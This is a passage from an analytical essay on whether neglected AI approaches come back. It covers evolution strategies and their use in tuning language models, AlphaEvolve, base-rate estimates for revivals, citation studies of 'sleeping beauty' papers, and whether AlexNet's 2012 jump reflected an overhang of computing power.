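The best weights are then x = 3 and y = 1, and the starting fitness is −10. The table shows two directions tried with σ = 0.1.

| Direction ε | F after adding 0.1ε | F after subtracting 0.1ε | Difference ÷ 0.2 | Result × ε |
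|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | −9.22 | −10.82 | 8 | (8, 8) |
| (1, −1) | −9.62 | −10.42 | 4 | (4, −4) |

The average of the last column is (6, 2), which is the true gradient. Moving the weights by a tenth of this gradient, to (0.6, 0.2), raises the fitness from −10 to −6.4.

### Why the noise grows with the number of weights

The example gives an exact result because the two directions are equally long and at right angles, which random directions rarely are. The first direction alone would have given (8, 8), which credits y with as much of the improvement as x, although x mattered three times as much. A score measures the effect of the whole change, so each weight gets credit or blame for the effects of all the others. This misplaced credit grows with the number of weights.

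Kaya and Hashemi (2026), in *EGGROLL, Unrolled*, give an exact formula for the case where fitness changes roughly in a straight line over the range of the perturbations. With d weights and N independent random directions,

expected squared error = ((d + 1) ÷ N) × (length of the true gradient)²

For a million weights and 10,000 directions, the error is about ten times as long as the gradient. For a billion weights and 30 directions, it is about 5,800 times as long.

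Backpropagation avoids this problem by computing the slope for every weight at once. It takes only about three times as much computation as running the network, judging by the saving Salimans and colleagues expected from leaving it out. Where backpropagation works, using evolution strategies instead therefore seems to waste a lot of computation.

Evolution strategies have a better chance in reinforcement learning, where the score usually comes from a game or simulator that backpropagation can't pass through. The usual "policy gradient" methods also estimate the gradient from random trials, but they add noise to the system's actions, whereas evolution strategies add it to the weights. Salimans and colleagues showed that policy gradient estimates get noisier as the number of actions in a trial grows, while evolution strategies' estimates don't. Evolution strategies should therefore do relatively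 well on long tasks where the reward comes only at the end.

They also argued that the number of weights exaggerates the difficulty. A simple model given two copies of every input has twice as many weights but the same problem to solve. Evolution strategies then behave exactly as before if the researcher halves the noise and the learning rate. On Atari video games, their larger networks did slightly better on average than their smaller ones.

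### The test in 2017

OpenAI's main novelty was a way to spread the work over many machines. Every processor had the random seeds the others used, so it could reconstruct their perturbations and needed to receive only their scores. A simulated humanoid took about 11 hours to learn to walk on one 18-core machine and 10 minutes on 80 such machines.

Salimans and colleagues used evolution strategies to train networks on 51 Atari games, for about an hour each on 720 processor cores. The networks beat the published results of A3C, a leading reinforcement learning method, on 23 games and did worse on 28. The two methods used about the same amount of computation, but evolution strategies needed three to ten times as much game experience to match A3C on most games. On six robot-control tasks, evolution strategies needed between 0.3 and 7.9 times as much experience as a strong policy gradient method.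 The method had been brittle until the team altered how the networks processed their inputs, so more computing power wasn't the only change.

The OpenAI work inspired a group at Uber to try a genetic algorithm. In *Deep Neuroevolution* (Such, Madhavan et al., 2017), they listed old algorithms that had begun to work remarkably well with enough data and computing power, starting with backpropagation, which is used to train neural networks. They asked whether methods that don't use gradients would be next.

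Their networks had more than four million weights, and many people had assumed a simple genetic algorithm would fail at that size. On 13 Atari games, the genetic algorithm beat each of three other methods on six games: the reinforcement learning methods A3C and DQN, and OpenAI's evolution strategies. It took about four hours per game on one desktop computer, compared with seven to ten days for DQN. Running it six times longer improved its score on every game.

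These comparisons were less demanding than they sound. DQN had trained on a fifth as many frames, and Such and colleagues used its original version, although better ones existed. Random search, which generates networks at random and keeps the best, beat DQN on three of the 13 games and A3C on six. On two games the genetic algorithm beat DQN's final score within one generation. Such and colleagues thought that gradient methods might be getting stuck on these games. Alternatively, a simple behaviour may have been enough to score well on them, in which case the results would be weak evidence of how evolution would do on harder problems.

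### What advocates expected and what followed

Kenneth Stanley, a long-standing advocate of evolving neural networks, co-wrote the Uber paper. Such and colleagues made the fairly modest prediction that the many enhancements from earlier research on genetic algorithms would improve results on reinforcement learning tasks. They tried one of these, novelty search, which Stanley had developed with Joel Lehman and which rewards new behaviour instead of high scores. It solved a maze full of dead ends on which the score-maximising methods failed. Salimans and colleagues hoped to renew interest in evolution strategies and planned to apply them to tasks with long time horizons.

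Some follow-up work came quickly, but the networks stayed small. *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (Qiu, Gan and colleagues, 2025) reviews the next eight years. In 2017, one group trained an image network of about three million weights and nearly matched ordinary gradient training when the population was large enough. In 2024, another group applied a genetic algorithm to about 9.5 million weights of a language network and got worse results than a standard gradient method. A 2025 study of evolution strategies still trained only about 2.5 million weights. Meanwhile, language models had reached billions of weights, and developers tuned them with reinforcement learning. Qiu and colleagues write that researchers neglected evolution strategies because they doubted the method would scale.

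By 2017, cheap computing had made evolution strategies, an old method, competitive on some tasks. They roughly tied with rival methods but used more data, so researchers who already had a working method had little reason to switch. AlexNet, by contrast, had won so clearly that most of its rivals changed methods.

### Tuning language models

Evolution strategies returned in 2025, when Qiu and colleagues at Cognizant AI Lab and MIT used them to tune every weight in language models with up to 8 billion weights. They tried only 30 random changes per generation, although earlier work on far smaller networks had used thousands. The team trained the models on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target.

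The rival method was GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning in which a model gives several answers to each question and training favours those that score above the group's average. Evolution strategies raised average accuracy across seven models by 36 percentage points, compared with 21 for GRPO. In most cases they needed less than a fifth as many training examples as GRPO to reach the same accuracy.

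Abdi, Gupta and colleagues at Berkeley repeated the comparison in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026), using the same evolutionary code but a different implementation of GRPO. The two studies have two models in common. The table gives percent accuracy on Countdown, using the better of Qiu and colleagues' two GRPO settings.

| Model | Study | Evolution strategies | GRPO |
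|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5, 1.5 billion weights | Qiu and colleagues | 37.3 | 14.8 |
| Qwen-2.5, 1.5 billion weights | Abdi and colleagues | 53.0 | 56.4 |
| Llama-3.2, 1 billion weights | Qiu and colleagues | 16.8 | 14.5 |
| Llama-3.2, 1 billion weights | Abdi and colleagues | 15.2 | 37.6 |

On the Llama model, evolution strategies scored about the same in both studies, but GRPO scored more than twice as high in the Berkeley study as in the one by Qiu and colleagues. The original advantage of evolution strategies was probably due in large part to a weak GRPO run, even though Qiu and colleagues had searched for good settings. Across four tasks and two models, GRPO won seven of the eight Berkeley comparisons, mostly by three or four points. *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (Hoy, Wang and Pan, 2026) also reports similar accuracy for the two methods. Evolution strategies thus seem roughly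 competitive for tuning, which is still remarkable given how noisy their estimates are.

### Why 30 random changes can be enough

According to the formula above, the noise in such a run should be thousands of times larger than the signal. *The Evolution Strategies Paradox* (2026) explains why this much noise can be harmless. Noise pushes the weights uphill as often as downhill, so on average it doesn't change how far a step moves along the true gradient. It does harm only when the step is large enough for the curvature of the fitness function to matter. With smaller steps, the improvement per step levels off at a population of about 30.

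In the two-weight example, one could add a third weight, z, that can change randomly without affecting F. For any given puzzle, a language model that has already learned from huge amounts of text may have a great many weights like z.

The weights that Countdown doesn't need may matter for something else, however. Abdi and colleagues tested their Qwen model on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, while it was learning Countdown. Its accuracy there fell by about 10 percent and kept falling after Countdown had stopped improving, whereas the model they trained with GRPO stayed stable. After 500 steps, evolution strategies had moved the weights about 1,000 times as far from their starting point as GRPO had. Most of that movement appears to be accumulated noise. Hoy and colleagues found that it matches the prediction for a random walk to within a few percent:

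squared distance ≈ α²Td ÷ N

where α is the learning rate and T the number of steps. Stopping early or using a larger population should therefore reduce the damage. The forgetting result itself comes from one model and one test of earlier skills. On another task, which rewarded short answers, Qiu and colleagues found that evolution strategies changed a model's outputs less than GRPO did.

Small populations can also fail for reasons unrelated to the number of weights. If two perturbed models are scored only as right or wrong, they often tie, and a tie doesn't show which change was better. In *Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning*, Cho and Han (2026) traced many failures to how the software rescales such scores. Without the rescaling, a population of just two was enough to improve models with 0.5 to 7 billion weights.

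Finding an improvement may not take several generations. *Neural Thickets* (2026), by Gan and Isola, describes a procedure that tries many random changes to a trained model's weights, keeps the best few models and combines their answers by vote. Gan and Isola infer that models that are good at particular tasks are common near the original weights. *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (2026) tested this by leaving the weights alone and adding noise to the model's output scores. This raised accuracy on a set of mathematics problems from 63.3 to 81.3 percent, compared with 74.7 percent for changes to the weights. Much of the gain may therefore come from selection and voting, so success with random changes is weak evidence that the weights themselves improved.

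### EGGROLL and training from scratch

Large populations are slow on GPUs because each member has its own version of every weight matrix. In *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025) sped up the computation with a method called EGGROLL, which builds each random change to a matrix by multiplying two short lists of random numbers. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, that takes 8,192 random numbers instead of about 16.8 million, and all members can share the calculation with the original weights. EGGROLL made training billion-weight models with large populations about 100 times faster. Kaya and Hashemi calculate that the shortcut raises the squared error by only 0.098 percent for a matrix of this size.

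A 1.5-billion-weight RWKV model reached 35 percent accuracy on Countdown with EGGROLL and 23 percent with GRPO, given the same hardware and time. RWKV is a recurrent design whose low memory use let EGGROLL generate 1,024 answers at once on a GPU, compared with 64 for GRPO. With transformers, which are more common, the two methods performed about equally.

Kaya and Hashemi then found a simple improvement. EGGROLL tests every random change in both directions, whereas their version tests each change once and compares its score with the average of the others. In the same running time, a 14-billion-weight model reached 52.8 percent on a set of mathematics problems with their version, compared with 44.7 percent with the original. They didn't test it against reinforcement learning, so the result doesn't show which approach is better. But an improvement of this size from a 37-line change to the code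 suggests that the method can be improved further.

Sarkar and colleagues also trained a small language model from scratch without backpropagation. The model used only 8-bit whole numbers, which makes training with gradients difficult. With a population of 1,048,576, it predicted text slightly better than a transformer of similar dimensions that learned by backpropagation from the same amount of data per step (3.40 bits per character against 3.58, where lower is better). However, the transformer was a weak baseline, since it learned by plain gradient descent without the refinements that developers normally use. Training without backpropagation also took about 180 times as many GPU-hours. That much extra computation could make sense if data were very scarce, but nobody could afford it for a leading language model.

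### AlphaEvolve

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve (2025) evolves computer programs instead of weights. Random changes to a program nearly always break it, so AlphaEvolve uses language models to propose the changes. According to *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), a language model modifies some of the better programs in the population, and an evaluator, usually supplied by the user, scores the results.

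According to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), only correct programs with high scores enter the database from which the next generation comes. To keep the population varied, AlphaEvolve can use separate groups of programs, called islands, or MAP-Elites, a method that keeps the best program of each type, such as the best short one and the best long one. Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune introduced MAP-Elites in 2015. In their 2017 paper, Clune and his Uber co-authors cited it among the enhancements they expected to help game-playing networks. It proved useful instead for writing programs with language models.

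According to *Towards Scientific Intelligence* (2025), a survey of AI systems for research, people have used AlphaEvolve to schedule work in data centres, speed up matrix multiplication and design circuits. Other developers have built an open-source system, *CodeEvolve* (2025), that matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine benchmarks.

The method works only where a program can score the candidates, and a good scoring rule can be hard to write. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), which studied people using AlphaEvolve for mathematics, reports that experts spent many months finding the constraints and scores that led it to valid solutions. These experts deserve part of the credit for the discoveries.

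### Whether evolutionary computation paid off

Evolutionary computation had already paid off before 2017. Salimans and colleagues noted that one evolution strategy, CMA-ES, had been very successful on problems with a low or medium number of variables. Evolutionary computation has since clearly revived as a component of other systems, as in AlphaEvolve. It could also revive as a way to tune language models, but Abdi and colleagues wrote in 2026 that current tuning methods were still based on gradients.

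The weaker claim that evolution has not become a rival route to general AI still holds. In AlphaEvolve, a language model trained by backpropagation supplies the variation. When researchers tune a language model with evolution strategies, backpropagation has already done most of the training, which seems to be why small populations succeed. EGGROLL's small model is the main exception, but its GPU bill shows that the method is far from competing on cost.

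Evolution strategies are also less of an alternative to gradients than their name suggests. In 2017, Such and colleagues pointed out that these strategies approximate the gradient and then follow it. Sarkar and colleagues later proved that, under certain conditions, the strategies' updates approach the ordinary gradient as networks grow. AlphaEvolve keeps more of the original evolutionary idea because it maintains a population of competing programs, but it uses a neural network to suggest changes instead of varying the programs blindly.

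Unsuitable hardware doesn't easily explain this outcome. Evolution strategies only need to run a network forwards, which GPUs do well, and the 2017 experiments worked on CPUs. Better software did help. EGGROLL achieved a hundredfold speed-up, so poor tools may have delayed work on language models. But faster software doesn't remove the noise in training billions of weights from scratch. To rival backpropagation, an evolutionary method would have to train a large model from random weights with a similar amount of compute.

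## How often neglected approaches come back

The records of capsule networks, spiking networks and evolutionary computation don't add up to a base rate, because anyone who picks cases from memory will pick famous ones. A fair count needs a list that nobody drew up with the outcome in mind. There are four steps:

1. Fix a start date.
2. List the approaches that sources from that date name.
3. Define neglect and revival before looking at what happened.
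4. Score every approach on the list.

"Neglected" and "dominant revival" need numerical definitions, or two people will score the same history differently. A researcher could call an approach neglected if fewer than 5 percent of papers at the main AI conferences use it for ten years running, and count it as a dominant revival only if its share later passes 30 percent. Any such threshold is arbitrary, but fixing it in advance stops people from changing it to suit an approach they favour.

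The mid-1990s make a good start date because neural networks were then in their second decline, thirty years have passed, and two surveys from the time describe what researchers were working on.

### The approaches visible in the mid-1990s

*Applications of Machine Learning and Rule Induction* (Langley and Simon, 1995) describes five camps to which machine learning researchers tended to belong. *The Five Tribes of Machine Learning* (Domingos, 2015) also divides the field into five schools and names the main method of each. The table pairs the two lists, though some of the pairs are only loosely related.

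| Langley and Simon, 1995 | Domingos, 2015 |
|---|---|
| Neural networks | Connectionists (backpropagation) |
| Genetic algorithms | Evolutionaries (genetic programming) |
| Instance-based learning, which compares new cases with stored ones | Analogizers (support vector machines) |
| Rule induction, which finds if–then rules in data | Symbolists (inverse deduction) |
| Analytic learning | No counterpart |
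| No counterpart | Bayesians (probabilistic inference) |

Someone listing neglected approaches today could easily forget analytic learning, which once had as much standing as neural networks. An analytic learning program solves a problem using rules it already has, works out why the solution succeeded, and stores the explanation as a shortcut for similar problems. In 1989 a leading journal published a volume on the paradigms of machine learning. dblp's *Artificial Intelligence, Volume 40* lists a 56-page article in it on explanation-based learning, the main form of analytic learning, and a 50-page article by Geoffrey Hinton on neural networks.

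Bayesian methods, which reason with probabilities, took its place. Langley and Simon mentioned them only in a footnote, where they described learning with probabilities as a young field with no practical applications that they knew of.

The other survey covers all of AI. *Strategic Directions in Artificial Intelligence* (Doyle and Dean, December 1996) is the report of a working group of 18 researchers. Most of the approaches it names were in use somewhere. Companies used expert systems, which apply rules taken from human specialists, to authorise credit and detect money laundering. Neural networks screened Pap smears and read handwriting, fuzzy logic controlled cameras and household appliances, and Bayesian networks diagnosed diseases and faulty printers. Few of these approaches were neglected in 1996, so a proper count would also have to record when each one fell out of favour.

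### What became of them

*We analyzed 16,625 papers to figure out where AI is headed next* (Hao, 2019), a study for MIT Technology Review, is a useful check on the later history. It tracks which words became more or less common in the abstracts of every paper in the AI section of a large online archive from 1993 to November 2018. The next table scores six approaches from the 1990s surveys by the three grades of revival.

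| Approach | Later history | Revival |
|---|---|---|
| Neural networks | Overtook other learning methods after 2012 (Hao) | Dominant method |
| Reinforcement learning | Spread quickly after AlphaGo (Hao) | Component |
| Knowledge-based systems, including expert systems and Cyc | Lost most researchers by the early 2000s (Hao), then returned in hybrids with neural networks (Scientific American) | Component |
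| Evolutionary computation | Provides the search method in AlphaEvolve | Component |
| Bayesian networks | Led in the 1990s, then lost ground (Hao) | None by 2018 |
| Analytic learning | Absent from the five schools of 2015 (Domingos) | None by 2015 |

If only dominance counts, one of the six came back, and it was neural networks. If components count too, four of the six did.

Reinforcement learning is the best candidate for a second major revival. Domingos told Hao that people in supervised learning, where a system learns from labelled examples, used to make fun of those who worked on it. Hao dates the change to October 2015, when DeepMind's AlphaGo beat "the world champion" at Go, but its opponent that month was the European champion, Fan Hui. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, in March 2016. AlphaGo also used a neural network to narrow down which moves to search.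 Reinforcement learning therefore came back partly because neural networks did, and counting them as two independent cases would overstate the evidence.

Neural networks had already had some success in games. Doyle and Dean attributed the success of the game-playing programs of their day to search and special hardware. But one of those programs, which had tied the world backgammon champion, was a neural network trained by reinforcement learning.

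Whether knowledge-based systems have come back depends on how broadly the approach is defined. Scientific American cites AlphaGeometry as a hybrid, which solves Olympiad problems with a neural network that learned from problems written in a symbolic language. Cyc inspired Google's Knowledge Graph, a database of more than 500 billion facts. But Cyc was meant to show that enough hand-written rules would give a machine common sense, and neither success came from that. The roboticist Leslie Kaelbling told the magazine that turning common sense into mathematics was "almost surely a bad idea".

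A complete count would have to score several more approaches. Fuzzy logic, which allows statements to be partly true, survives at least as an idea, since some hybrid systems give statements a truth value between 0 and 1. Inductive logic programming, which learns rules in the language of formal logic, was recent work in 1995. It relies on inverse deduction, so one of the schools in Domingos's list 20 years later still covered it. Researchers in the mid-1990s were also working on cognitive architectures such as Soar, which try to reproduce the whole organisation of the mind, and on behaviour-based robotics, which builds robots from simple reactions instead of detailed maps. Judging these fairly would require figures on how many people have used them since.

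The start date excludes some candidates. Reservoir computing, which trains only the output layer of a fixed random network, and hierarchical temporal memory, a design based on the brain's cortex, both date from the 2000s, so they belong in a later cohort with capsule networks. Adding them to this cohort because people are arguing about them now would bring back the bias that the start date is meant to remove.

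Hao also gives a longer history, in which a different technique led in nearly every decade. Neural networks led in the late 1950s and the 1960s, symbolic methods in the 1970s, knowledge-based systems in the 1980s, Bayesian networks in the 1990s, support vector machines in the 2000s and neural networks again in the 2010s. Of these five techniques, only neural networks regained the lead after losing it.

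This check is rough because the archive's papers are only a fraction of the field's work. They start in 1993, so they can't support the claims about earlier decades. Counting words is also imprecise, since "network", one of the fastest-growing words, also occurs in "Bayesian network". Domingos expected the pattern to continue, which would have meant a new leading method in the 2020s. Neural networks still led in late 2026, so regular turnover looks less like a general rule than it did in 2019.

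### From a count to a base rate

The following example is illustrative, and its numbers are invented. Suppose that a complete list contains 12 neglected approaches and that one of them, neural networks, later became dominant. With so few cases, the simple share of 1 in 12 is unreliable, and if there had been no revivals it would give a chance of exactly zero. Laplace's rule of succession avoids that by adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure:

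estimated chance = (revivals + 1) ÷ (approaches + 2)

This is the right estimate for someone who thought, before counting, that every rate from 0 to 100 percent was equally likely. Here the estimate is (1 + 1) ÷ (12 + 2), or about 14 percent.

But neural networks are on the list because their revival prompted the question. They would be on it however rare revivals were, so their success isn't evidence of how rare revivals are. Leaving them out gives (0 + 1) ÷ (11 + 2), which is 1 in 13, or about 8 percent.

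Even that figure isn't very reliable, because all of it comes from the imaginary success. Another common rule adds half a success and half a failure, which gives 0.5 ÷ 12, or about 4 percent. Eleven cases without a revival also can't rule out a much higher rate. If each approach had a 20 percent chance of returning, there would still be a 9 percent chance that none of the 11 did.

Neither estimate includes a period of time, which a forecaster needs. One way to include it is to count approach-years, so that one approach observed for one year adds 1 to the total. Twelve approaches observed for 30 years make 360 approach-years, and one revival in that time is a rate of 1 in 360 per year. If the rate is constant and the approaches are independent, then

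chance of at least one revival = 1 − e^(−approaches × years ÷ 360)

The chance of a comeback within ten years is about 3 percent for a single approach and about 26 percent for at least one of 11. A researcher who has bet on one neglected approach should therefore expect to be disappointed, though it would not be very surprising if one of the 11 returned.

These percentages still include the neural network revival. Without it, there are 330 approach-years and no revivals, so the best estimate of the rate is zero. But even a rate of 9 percent per approach per decade would have a 5 percent chance of producing no revivals in that time. The chance that at least one of the 11 approaches returns within ten years could therefore be anywhere from almost zero to about 63 percent, the figure implied by the 9 percent rate.

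The approaches may not be independent either. A new, cheaper kind of chip could bring back several at once, and a breakthrough in one can help another, as neural networks helped reinforcement learning. Revivals would then come in clusters, and a decade without any would be weak evidence that the next decade will have none.

### Failures that may not be final

Someone making this count in 1995 would have scored neural networks as a failure, or at best as a niche success in check reading and medical screening. AlexNet showed in 2012 that this score was wrong. The count is censored in the same way today, because any approach now marked "none" in the table could still succeed later.

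Counting approach-years partly solves this problem, because it treats an approach as having failed to return only for the years observed so far. The share of approaches that have returned means little without the length of the observation period. At the constant rate of 1 in 360 per year, 3 percent of neglected approaches would return within ten years, 8 percent within 30 and 24 percent within a century.

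Censoring helps advocates less than it may seem to. An approach's failure so far doesn't prove that it will never work, but this is also true of the approaches that never will. An advocate who says that neural networks also looked finished in 1995 still has to explain why the neglected approach is more like neural networks than like analytic learning, which was on the same list.

### Failures missing from the list

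The opposite error makes revivals look too common, because forgotten failures are left out of the count. For example, Gwern counts three winners among the 272 car companies that existed in 1909. Someone who listed early car makers from memory would leave out most of the other 269.

Sources from the period reduce this error but don't remove it. Doyle and Dean's main list covers AI's major contributions, so an approach that had already failed by 1996 had little chance of appearing. Langley and Simon named only camps large enough to have a name. Both sources leave out approaches that only a few people worked on for a few years.

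Suppose that the invented list of 12 left out 24 obscure approaches, none of which ever came back. Excluding neural networks as before, there are now no revivals among 35 approaches, and Laplace's rule gives 1 in 37, or about 3 percent instead of 8 percent. Nobody knows how many approaches are missing from the real list, or therefore how large this correction should be. It matters most for obscure approaches, because a base rate from well-known ones, which had conferences, products and followers, is probably too high for an approach that had none of these.

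Some approaches that appear to have failed in AI have succeeded as separate fields. Doyle and Dean list subjects that AI helped to launch and that later became independent, including constraint programming (finding values that satisfy a set of conditions) and object-oriented programming, now a standard way of writing software. Someone searching AI conferences would find little about object-oriented programming and might conclude that it had been abandoned.

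### A larger sample from scientific papers

Databases of scientific papers include both failures and successes, and they contain millions of cases instead of a dozen. Researchers who study citations call a paper a "sleeping beauty" if other scientists hardly cite it for years and then cite it heavily.

In *Dormitory of Physical and Engineering Sciences*, van Raan (2015) searched publications from 1980 to 2013 for papers that were rarely cited at first but cited more often later. In engineering and computer science, 1,155,532 papers averaged at most one citation a year in their first ten years. Only 367 of these, about 3 in 10,000, averaged at least five a year over the next ten. Because this rate is calculated from papers that had been overlooked, it is the one a researcher with an overlooked paper would want to know.

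The rate depends heavily on the definitions, as van Raan's figures for physics show. In every row, the second period lasts ten years.

| Citations at first | Citations a year afterwards | Overlooked papers | Later successes | Per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At most 1 a year for 5 years | At least 5 | 1,522,091 | 1,801 | 11.8 |
| At most 1 a year for 10 years | At least 5 | 1,035,533 | 389 | 3.8 |
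| At most 1 a year for 10 years | At least 10 | 1,035,533 | 41 | 0.4 |
| None for 10 years | At least 5 | 330,189 | 3 | 0.1 |

The highest rate is about 130 times the lowest, and nothing about the papers has changed except where van Raan drew the lines.

Van Raan had earlier found that the chance of late success falls steeply with time for papers with almost no citations, but that time matters less for papers that a few people kept citing. If approaches behave the same way, even a small following greatly improves the chance of a late revival, and a constant rate like 1 in 360 overstates the chances of approaches that have had no following for decades. Neural networks kept a conference and a commercial product through their second decline, so they resemble the papers that a few people kept citing.

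Censoring affects this sample too. A paper needs ten quiet years and ten successful ones to count, so no paper published after 1994 could qualify. One of the successes, a theoretical paper on thin sheets of silicon by two researchers at the Japanese telephone company NTT, came out that year and would have been excluded if it had appeared a year later. It went almost unnoticed for nearly 15 years, then drew so many citations at the end of the period that its average passed the threshold.

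Some researchers think that fixed thresholds make late success look too exceptional. Across 22 million papers from more than a century, Ke, Ferrara and colleagues (2015), in *Defining and Identifying Sleeping Beauties in Science*, scored each paper by how far its citations lagged behind steady growth. They drew a straight line from the paper's citations in its first year to those in its peak year, then added up the yearly shortfalls:

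B = Σ (citations on the line − actual citations) ÷ (actual citations, or 1 if there were none)

A paper with no citations until its tenth year, when it gets 10, has shortfalls of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 9, so B is 45. If the same 10 citations come in its twentieth year instead, B is 95. If a paper's citations grow steadily, B is 0.

Ke and colleagues found no gap in the scores separating sleeping beauties from ordinary papers, and concluded that the phenomenon is "not exceptional". This can be reconciled with van Raan's figures, because he also describes a continuous range from mild cases to extreme ones, and Ke and colleagues agree that the vast majority of papers have low scores. Mild delays are common, but long neglect followed by great success is rare.

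Their most extreme cases often became important outside the field where they first appeared. A count of AI approaches that covered only AI research would miss such revivals. Many of these extreme cases also took more than 50 years to become important, which is longer than the time since the mid-1990s surveys.

A paper is a poor stand-in for an approach, however. Most of the million overlooked papers were probably minor results with no one to argue for them, so 3 in 10,000 is probably far too low for an approach with a community behind it. A paper can also be neglected while its idea is in daily use. One of the most delayed papers in Ke and colleagues' ranking is a 1901 paper by the statistician Karl Pearson, which introduced what is now called principal component analysis, a way of summarising many measurements with a few. Statisticians used the technique for decades before citations of the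 paper rose sharply. The papers are better evidence about method, because they show that the revival rate can vary a hundredfold with the definitions, even when the records are complete.

### When neglect is evidence

A base rate describes neglected approaches as a group. People who cite the neural network revival sometimes suggest something further, that being neglected is itself a good sign. Whether it is depends on a likelihood ratio, which measures how much more probable a piece of evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false:

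likelihood ratio = share of eventual winners that the field once neglected ÷ share of losers that it once neglected

Suppose the field once neglected 50 percent of eventual winners and 80 percent of losers. Learning that an approach was neglected should then multiply its odds of winning by 0.5 ÷ 0.8 = 0.625. If its chance was 10 percent before, its odds were 1 to 9, and the chance falls to about 6.5 percent. Learning that the field never neglected it would instead raise the chance to about 22 percent, because 50 percent of winners but only 20 percent of losers were never neglected.

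Neglect would be a good sign only if the field neglected a larger share of the approaches that eventually work than of those that never do. That seems unlikely, because researchers usually drop an approach that keeps failing. Given enough time, they should neglect nearly 100 percent of the approaches that never work, which leaves almost no room for the other share to be larger. Unsuitable hardware, which is Hooker's explanation for the neglect of neural networks, can bring the two shares closer together, but even if they were equal, neglect would only be uninformative.

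The share of winners that were once neglected may also be lower than 50 percent. Of the six periods of leadership in Hao's history, only the last clearly followed a long spell of neglect. The Bayesian networks of the 1990s may be a second case, which would make it two of six. Doyle and Dean write that early AI researchers largely rejected economists' models of choice, which rely on probabilities, partly because nobody could compute with them efficiently. Bayesian networks solved much of that problem.

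Other approaches succeeded without first being neglected. Support vector machines, which separate two classes by the boundary with the widest margin, took their modern form in the 1990s and led the field in the following decade. Researchers at Google introduced transformers in 2017, and within a few years nearly every leading language model used them. Transformers are a kind of neural network, so they owe something to the earlier revival. But anyone who looked for the next important idea only among neglected ones in 2017 would have missed them.

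## Whether the delay of neural networks built up an overhang

Neglected approaches may rarely return, but those that do might return very fast if an overhang of unused computing power or data has built up in the meantime.

### How an overhang would work

Suppose a method's score rises by 5 points whenever computing power doubles, and computing power doubles every two years. Researchers who keep working on the method gain 25 points in ten years. If they drop it for ten years instead, computing power still grows 32-fold, and whoever picks the method up again could gain all 25 points within months.

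An overhang builds up only if the extra computing power was available and nobody was using it for the method. If the method needed a chip that didn't exist yet, nothing accumulated. The method also has to be able to use the extra computing power. One that runs out of training data after two doublings gains 10 points, not 25. Finally, the gain has to come suddenly. If researchers need ten years to learn how to use the extra chips, the same 25 points arrive gradually.

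*Computing overhang*, an entry on LessWrong, a forum about rationality and AI, defines the term as a situation in which a new algorithm makes far better use of existing computing power. The order was different with neural networks, because the algorithm was old and the chips were new. Either order could produce a jump, but only if researchers had left something unused.

### The size of AlexNet's jump

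AI Impacts, a research group that studies past technological change to help forecast AI, measured how much AlexNet improved on earlier results when it won the ImageNet contest in 2012. Every team in 2010 and 2011 mislabelled at least 25 percent of the images, according to the group's *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition*, while AlexNet mislabelled 16.4 percent. The group calculated that this improvement equalled 3, 4 or 6 years of progress at the earlier rate, depending on the scale.

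The yearly best error rates in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), by Olga Russakovsky and colleagues, were 28.2, 25.8 and 16.4 percent. They give the same answers if one divides the second year's gain by the first and subtracts the year that passed anyway:

years ahead = (gain from 2011 to 2012 ÷ gain from 2010 to 2011) − 1

| Scale | Gain, 2010 to 2011 | Gain, 2011 to 2012 | Years ahead |
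|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate, in percentage points | 2.4 | 9.4 | 2.9 |
| Logarithm (base 2) of the error rate | 0.128 | 0.654 | 4.1 |
| 1 ÷ error rate | 0.0033 | 0.0222 | 5.7 |

AI Impacts considers the last two scales more plausible, because cutting an error rate from 50 to 49 percent is easier than cutting it from 2 to 1 percent. The group was testing for jumps of more than ten years, and the jump did not exceed that on any of the scales. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2017), a reprint of the AlexNet paper with a new prologue, gives a slightly lower error of 15.3 percent for the winning entry. That figure would change the results to about 3, 5 and 7 years.

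The shortage of data matters more than the choice of scale. The contest was only two years old, so the earlier trend is a single change between the 2010 and 2011 winners. If the 2010 winner had had an error rate of 27 percent instead of 28.2, the jump on the plain scale would be about seven years, and at 30 percent it would be about one. The best of AlexNet's rivals in 2012 had an error rate of 26.2 percent, slightly worse than the previous year's winner, so the older methods may have stalled, and a slower trend would make the jump look larger. AlexNet was clearly far ahead of the other entries, but nobody can say with much confidence by how many years.

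### Progress outside the contest

Nobody entered a deep network in the ImageNet contest in 2010 or 2011, according to *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning* (2019). The contest therefore compared AlexNet with other methods, and its results couldn't show any progress that neural networks had made in those years. Neural networks had already been winning other contests for several years. Jürgen Schmidhuber, whose group produced some of these results, lists them in *My First Deep Learning System of 1991 + Deep Learning Timeline 1962-2013* (2013). Deep recurrent networks won three handwriting competitions in 2009, the first official contest wins for deep learning.

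The next year, Cireşan, Meier and colleagues set a record on the MNIST digits with plain backpropagation, many layers and a graphics card (*Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition*, 2010). Their network had an error rate of 0.35 percent, compared with 0.39 for the best earlier method. Training took 114.5 hours on the card, which ran backpropagation about 40 times faster than an ordinary processor. Without it, training would have taken roughly six months. They concluded that progress in hardware might matter more than progress in algorithms. *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Committee of Deep Neural Nets on GPUs* (2011) reported that groups of such networks also beat all previously published methods.

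Measuring jumps in years can be misleading, as MNIST shows. The record error rate fell from 0.40 percent in 2003 to 0.39 in 2006, then to 0.35 in 2010. At the earlier pace, the second drop would have taken 12 years, but it took four. By the same calculation as before, the 2010 result was eight years ahead of the trend, which is more than AlexNet on any scale, although the improvement was only four digits out of 10,000.

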